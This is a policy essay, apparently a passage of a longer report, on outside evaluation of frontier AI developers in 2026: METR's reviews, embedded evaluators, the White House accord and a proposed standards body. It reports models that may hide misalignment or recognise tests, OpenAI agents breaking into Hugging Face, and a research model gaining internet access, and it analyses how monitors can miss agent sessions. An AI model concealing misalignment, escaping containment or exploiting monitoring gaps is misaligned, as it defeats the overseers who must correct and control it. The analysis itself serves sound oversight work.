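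METR's review of the misalignment part of the August report shows how much an outsider can learn from a document. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues roughly that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It considers them very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing. Where misalignment does exist, Anthropic argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It calls mitigation "likely" for misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, where misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

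Anthropic supports the second of these claims with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models' alignment. How strongly these four arguments together support the claim depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each had a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a badly misaligned model and their errors were independent, all four would fail together once in 625 cases. If two of them always erred together, that would rise to once in 125, and if all four did, to once in five. A model that is good at hiding its inclinations could cause such shared errors, because it would pass the alignment tests and its predecessors might have passed theirs in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models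 may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess is that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They base this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

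If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that finding becomes less reassuring with every stronger model, and a company that relies on it needs either better safeguards or slower progress. METR also found weaknesses that month in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's list of updates.

METR had more access when it examined whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, and expected Anthropic to revise the text. For the August report, METR saw a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's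 early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR made a stronger claim, saying that from her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic wrote that threshold, updated it after its previous risk report, and made the first judgement about whether its models had crossed it. Without METR, few people outside the company could have challenged that judgement.

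### What an embedded evaluator is meant to do

An embedded evaluator can look for information that a company left out of its risk report, while a reviewer of the report depends on what the company chose to include.

Companies granted this access slowly. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Two years later, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report by reading existing internal documents, sending written questions and interviewing key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

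Anthropic says that employee-like access lets evaluators observe models during training and follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes the company as saying that this will help them identify blind spots. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigates an incident by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Studying those conditions requires inside access. Someone who tests a finished model may catch it cheating, but needs the training records to find out whether the developer had been rewarding it for cheating.

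Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises four conditions that Anthropic has set for evaluators of its strongest models. The evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company. They also need access to information about how Anthropic trained the models and how the safeguards work, and they must be free to publish what they observe.

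The company admits that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and they have more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Employee-level access gives evaluators as many documents as an employee has, and a small team that also designs its own tests will leave many of them unread. He would treat the findings as those of a pilot and add evaluators as the models become more capable.

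Having many examiners with legal powers does not guarantee success either. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders in London lost about $6 billion, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had kept information from its regulator. On-site examiners are useful only if the company's staff are willing, or obliged, to show them what matters.

### What Anthropic has granted

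On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with roughly the equipment and permissions that Amodei had described in September. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is building three tiers of access.

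| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can demand redactions only within narrow categories it has defined in advance. An evaluator that thinks a redaction is unjustified can say so publicly without revealing the hidden text. These terms are a real improvement on those of METR's October review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and METR did not change its conclusions.

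Anthropic seems to have changed its position considerably in a few days. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. By 8 October, the talks with Anthropic had changed. The company replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

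METR is an exception so far. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

### What OpenAI has granted

Altman promised employee-level access on the day Amodei published his September essay. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz examines these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the agreements concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

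| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
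| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The subjects are important and Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices, but the evaluators have much less access than employees. They are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

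Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had withheld something, but might not know whether it was trivial.

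OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention Altman's broader pledge. It says it has tried to balance deep access with security and confidentiality while the norms for such work are unsettled. It hopes to expand some of the projects. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, and METR has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

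Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the November terms a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz points out that, whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. That would make a right to interview staff less useful.

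### Secrets, security and time

The companies worry most about trade secrets, because an evaluator who knows how one developer designs and trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor. Anthropic says it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR, so that colleagues on other projects can't see its material.

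Companies and evaluators have also discussed stricter measures, such as having employees watch the embedded teams at work or barring evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another. Both would protect secrets but weaken the evaluations. Staff may say less to evaluators when a colleague is watching. Evaluators who can't move between companies lose the chance to compare them, and the field already has few qualified people to share among companies.

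Security is also a reasonable concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is a more attractive target than one that only tests their public products. Every developer that gives it access also depends on its defences.

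The hardest cases are those in which the information a company wants to keep secret is also evidence for the evaluator's conclusions. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show others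 how to go faster.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable, because a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the argument would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. As long as no regulator has the right to see that evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

The most ordinary obstacle is lack of time. METR and the research group Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed the additional transcripts. Such gaps can be accidental, as with the transcripts Anthropic overlooked.

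### How independent the evaluators are

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 and can pay for its own work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

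Some of these ties are personal. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article from a conservative outlet, also points to links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who founded two organisations associated with the movement, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. He also co-wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed in 2025.

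These facts do not show that METR goes easy on Anthropic, and its record suggests that it doesn't. It found the February report's conclusion poorly supported, judged the August report's methods inadequate, and thought Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. Critics could reply that such findings fit a belief METR and Anthropic share, that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. A harsh review weakens the suspicion that METR protects Anthropic, but it does little to weaken the suspicion that both exaggerate the danger. More evaluators with different backgrounds would help with the second suspicion, especially if some had no connection to the movement.

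In September, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture has a different background but a more direct conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic confirmed that it will fund the work directly and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They were already running a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership.

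More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. Faculty may still do good technical work, and a firm that helps companies deploy AI will know about failures that a research nonprofit rarely sees. But Accenture could lose business if it offends Anthropic. Anthropic says that pooled or government sources should eventually fund the work. Anthropic would then no longer pay Accenture directly for evaluation, but the two companies would still have their joint business.

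Evaluators also depend on the company for access, no matter who pays them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood were unusually open about this in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Outside funding doesn't remove that pressure, because the company still controls access, but a legal right of access would.

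### Slowing down alone

Even a fully independent evaluator can only report a danger, and the company still has to act on it. OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop frontier work without a law or an agreement with its rivals. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

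OpenAI lost eleven days of frontier training to the September pause, a noticeable but bearable loss and shorter than Anthropic's later six-week delay. OpenAI stopped to deal with a containment failure and then resumed, which is closer to a stop for repairs than to pacing. The episode is good evidence that a company can halt its largest projects at short notice, but much weaker evidence that a company would stay slow for a year while its rivals caught up.

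### Why a company would let evaluators in

Amodei stresses recruitment most as a motive, and he says that customers and the media sometimes exert a similar pull. Employees who leave also add to the pressure. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and said publicly that the companies building AI aren't being nearly careful enough. A developer that wants to keep people like him has a reason to let outsiders check how careful it is, but less reason if it expects them to confirm his criticism.

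Customers have a practical interest in outside evaluation because they give AI agents access to their own data and systems. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who welcomed METR's access to Anthropic, argues that models going rogue are also a business risk for the developer. Evaluators can find weaknesses before they become expensive, and METR's earlier work at Anthropic found some. Reducing business risk is probably the least controversial reason to admit outside evaluators, but it is also a reason to prefer those who report privately.

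Liability could give a company reason to admit outside evaluators, because after an accident it could show a court that it had taken care by following their advice. But if it had ignored the advice, the evaluators' report would be evidence that it knew about the danger, which gives a cautious lawyer reason to keep the findings narrow or confidential.

Companies may also hope to influence regulation. They present outside evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, CNA reports, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. A developer that already has evaluators can argue that stricter rules are unnecessary, or that new rules should follow the arrangements it has chosen. Anthropic instead wants the law to require evaluators. Such a law would add relatively little to what Anthropic has already accepted, and would impose the same scrutiny on competitors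 that have so far avoided it.

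## The White House accord on internal checks and outside auditors

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also promised to bring in outside auditors, though on much looser terms than Anthropic's. Their promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement about how developers should check their own models, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers today's systems, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

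Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Nearly two dozen technology executives attended the White House lunch where the accord was agreed, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most important non-signatories, since both develop models and rent out data centres to other developers.

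Zuckerberg was the main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Rival companies could agree within days partly because one of them had written the text and it contained few commitments that the others would find painful.

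### The four layers

The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The table follows the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
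| Internal team | To have a team ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | The team's size and its power over product managers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent organisation assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Which organisation, what it examines and how often |
| Board committee | To have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Who sits on the committee, and when it must stop a model |

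Large companies already check their financial accounts in much this way. Staff keep the books, an internal team checks them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of directors hears from all three. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made the directors' committee responsible for hiring the outside auditor and created a body to inspect audit firms. The accord has neither provision, so the managers who run the controls could choose the auditor who examines those controls.

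The phrase "as intended" also limits what an audit can show, because the auditor takes the company's intention as given. If a company intends its monitor to check one agent log in ten, and the monitor does so, the control passes even though the other nine go unchecked. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained more generally that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026)).

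Eastland points out that, in the text, companies "should" put the four layers in place, which sounds like advice. The closing lines are firmer, because the signatories describe their companies as committed to doing so.

### How a report would travel

Suppose a company has a monitor that reads the logs of its AI agents and raises an alarm when an agent probes somebody else's network. The company moves some agents to new computers, and an engineer forgets to connect their logs to the monitor, which now misses 3 percent of the agents' sessions. Those sessions raise no alarms, so everything looks fine to the staff who run the controls.

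The internal team could find the fault by counting. If the agents ran 100,000 sessions last week and the monitor read 97,000 logs, it missed 3,000. The team would have the engineers connect the missing logs to the monitor, search the unread sessions for break-ins, and tell the board committee.

If the internal team never makes that comparison, the outside auditor might still catch the fault. One method is to stage harmless break-ins in sessions chosen at random and see whether the monitor notices. Assuming that it catches every break-in in the logs it reads, the probability that *n* staged break-ins reveal the gap is

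1 − 0.97ⁿ

The auditor has a 46 percent chance of finding the gap with 20 staged break-ins and a 95 percent chance with 100. If the contract covers only the old computers, the chance is zero however many break-ins are staged, but the company would have kept its promise in all three cases.

An employee who knows about the missing logs could save the auditor work by reporting them, but needs a way to do so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others, but that may not reassure an engineer who wants to report a colleague's mistake quietly.

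Suppose the auditor finds the gap, and the engineers want six weeks to close it. Because the auditor and the internal team both report to the board committee, a manager who wants to keep the agents running would struggle to hide the problem from the directors. This reporting line is probably the most useful feature of the design. The committee has to ensure that the company closes the gap, but it can let the agents keep running unmonitored for those six weeks. At a company with a controlling shareholder, such as Zuckerberg at Meta, the directors may also have to overrule the person whose votes put them on the board.

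A real committee would have to consider far more than one fault. Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026) cites an Axios report from the weekend before the signing that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Directors who meet a few times a year can discuss only a handful, so someone below them has to decide which incidents are serious, and the accord has no rule for that.

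The report also doesn't have to go beyond the committee. The company doesn't have to tell a regulator, its customers or the owners of the networks its agents may have probed. The other five signatories would hear about the fault only if someone chose to mention it at one of their meetings.

### What the text leaves open

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, adds that they did not settle who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that audits controls it helped to design. She also warns that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells such audits and might gain from stricter rules about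 who may perform them, but the arithmetic above supports her. An auditor who stages 20 break-ins can give a company the same certificate as one who stages 100.

The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any findings. A company could therefore announce that it had passed an audit without publishing the report.

The accord has no penalties either, and Trump called it "morally binding". The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that it may have more force than that, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC would find it easy to prove that a company had no auditor, but very hard to prove that its controls were not "robust".

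It is unclear whether the FTC would want to bring such a case. *Incumbent Advantage*, on the blog AI Central, reports that the day after the signing, the agency disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over how they contain their agents and what they disclose. But it reports too that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors by raising the cost of compliance. An official who believes that may not be eager to punish a company for auditing itself too leniently.

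The Cato Institute also sees a danger to the companies, because the accord sets no limits on how the government may punish one that falls short. Officials could choose their own sanction, up to using export controls to keep a model off the market, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. A written scale of penalties would protect developers from arbitrary punishment, in addition to protecting the public.

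### The December timetable

The September text set no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

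These dates make some vague promises specific enough that a company can visibly break them. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor who starts in late December could hardly test controls against minimum standards that may not exist until the end of January. If the board committees meet on time, they will probably review their companies' compliance before any auditor has reported on it. That may be acceptable for a first meeting, but the directors eventually need to see an audit.

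The officials came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October and that had adopted its charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is therefore due at about the start of February, just after the companies' second deadline, so the task force could at least report which companies had met their deadlines, though none of those deadlines is for sending it audit results.

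ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its four November agreements with evaluators to the accord. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, but they seem to cover only part of it so far. All four projects concern alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models, while the accord also covers controls against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI describes the projects as a first phase, so others may follow.

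Anthropic could reasonably count METR, Accenture and SecureBio towards its promise. The end of December will be an early test of whether the accord changes what Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do.

### A shared format or a shared standard

In the staged proposals, the second stage begins when the leading developers share a standard. The accord gives them only a common organisational structure. Every signatory is to have controls, a team, an auditor and a committee, but the signatories do not have to agree on how safe a model must be. One company could refuse to release a model that helps a novice culture a dangerous virus, while another released a similar model and only logged the conversations. Both would pass their audits if their controls worked as intended.

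The accord mostly lets six companies audit themselves in the same format, with an outsider added. The outsider is an improvement at any company that had no such arrangement. In his September plan, Amodei could commit only Anthropic and ask others to follow. Within three weeks, the heads of five other companies had agreed to some form of outside assessment, though much less than he had proposed. The accord's "auditor or evaluator" might have a desk and an employee's permissions, or might visit for a week and read what the company hands over.

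A weak promise shared by many companies can also undercut a stronger one made by a single company. In September, OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access. Its November agreements were much narrower, and OpenAI measured them against the accord rather than against its September promise. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have granted more access without the accord, but the accord gave it a standard that was easier to meet.

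Two provisions could still turn the format into a standard. The first is the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The second is the set of minimum standards due in January. If the six companies adopt the same minimum, they will have a full industry standard, but the White House calls these standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

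The signatories also wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress is already considering bills that overlap with the accord. People who were at the lunch disagree about how much is left to do. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

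### The argument over self-policing

Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the signing that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He has also long treated AI as a race that the United States must win, and rules might slow American developers down. Huang added a commercial argument that companies earn trust through safety. On this view, a developer with careless controls will lose customers even without regulation.

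The Cato Institute argues that companies can adapt a voluntary commitment as the technology changes, whereas a law written in advance tends to be too prescriptive. Companies can also choose an auditor for its expertise without waiting for a government to license one. After an accident, audits may help a court judge whether the company was reckless or followed the best practice of the time and still missed something. That benefit depends on the audits being thorough and the court being able to obtain them.

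Even accepting outside auditors was a change for this administration. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, and that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump had called fears of catastrophe a hoax. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents followed, and in a Quinnipiac poll shortly before the midterm elections, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. The accord let Trump respond to those voters without creating a regulator.

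Huang's argument from trust works best when the people a model harms are its developer's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and the victims of an engineered pathogen would be bystanders too. Customers who hear about such incidents may still leave, but the developer bears only a fraction of the harm, and perhaps none if nobody traces the attack. This is the usual economic reason for regulating a dangerous industry, and better internal controls do not remove it.

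Common Dreams reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". AI Central objects that every signatory already runs all four layers, so the companies promised nothing new. It adds that if Congress later makes the layers compulsory, the companies will have written rules they already meet, while smaller competitors pay to catch up. Its claim that all the signatories already run the four layers looks exaggerated. In December the companies gave themselves until the end of the month to form an internal team and hire an auditor, which would be odd if all six already had both.

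The second claim depends on whom a law would cover. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford an auditor. But the accord also refers to deploying such models, and Crowell & Moring observe that far more companies deploy them than train them. The four layers would heavily burden a small firm that builds a product on another company's model.

The Cato Institute concedes that keeping the accord voluntary has a drawback, because a new frontier developer would not have agreed to it. A court might eventually hold that developer to the accord as the industry's customary practice, but that would require a lawsuit, and probably an accident before it.

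### The 2023 commitments

Most of these companies had already made similar promises to the White House. In July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations.

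A 2025 study that scored all sixteen companies on these promises found wide differences between them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was little more than 50 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their model weights. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had good security that outsiders could not see.

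The accord improves on the earlier promises by making directors responsible for seeing that the company fixes problems, covering models still in training and, since December, setting dates. It is weaker on disclosure, though. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor, but without published findings, outsiders could not run a study like the 2025 one on the quality of the controls.

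Three months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The companies had said they would keep their commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed such a law, so the earlier promise to publish reports on their models still stands for every signatory of the accord except xAI.

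## The proposed industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could write the shared safety standard the accord lacks. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to create a body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test the most capable models before release. By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government.

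### Hassabis's proposal

The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as "frontier-class". It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Other tests would check whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around safeguards. The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter, and drop those that had become too easy.

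Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to attract world-class staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants independent experts to hold most of the board seats, with the rest going to industry, government and open-source developers. In his written proposal, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

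At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before releasing it. Thirty days is the maximum, so sharing a model two days before release would also count as taking part. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would also help developers fix serious weaknesses discovered after release and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became grave enough.

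Testing just before release has the same weakness as Amodei's June scheme, since a model can break out of an internal test or speed up AI research before any customer sees it.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a more modest version, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" under a federal agency. Its members would publish safety frameworks and declare before each major release that they had followed them. They could also hire an outside auditor once a year to check. Tests against common standards would come later. This version could start sooner because auditors already know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures. But a company with a lax framework could still pass, as it could under the accord.

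### When the tests would become compulsory

Hassabis writes that the tests could quickly become a condition for the US market once someone has shown the protocol to be "effective and robust". He doesn't say who would have to show this, or to whom. Only the government can keep a model off the market, so Congress or a federal agency would have to make the final decision. They would probably rely on evidence from the body itself, which would gain power if it found its own tests reliable. Developers with seats on its board might prefer to keep finding faults, because that would keep the tests voluntary. It would be safer to have the protocol judged by someone with no stake in the result.

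One way to check the tests would be to give the testers models that researchers have secretly trained to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the testers catch all *n* of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest miss rate consistent with that result is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Catching 20 out of 20 would still be consistent with missing 14 percent of such models. To bring that figure below 1 percent, the testers would have to catch 299 out of 299. Researchers could probably produce that many from a small model, but the result might not hold for the largest ones. If the body revised its tests every quarter, it would also have to keep renewing the evidence.

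The first results may make developers look better than they should, because the developers would help design the tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write tests that developers can't see in advance, so that they can't train their models to pass them. It would make sense to wait for those tests before deciding whether the protocol works. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find considerable ambiguity even about what to standardise in advanced AI, when to do it and who should be responsible.

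The history of the American power grid suggests that a disaster may instead trigger the move to compulsory standards. Google cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the grid, as one precedent for its proposed organisation. The electricity industry founded the corporation in 1968, and utilities followed its standards voluntarily for decades. Congress voted to make such standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Nobody had first shown that the existing standards were effective.

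### How brokers regulate themselves

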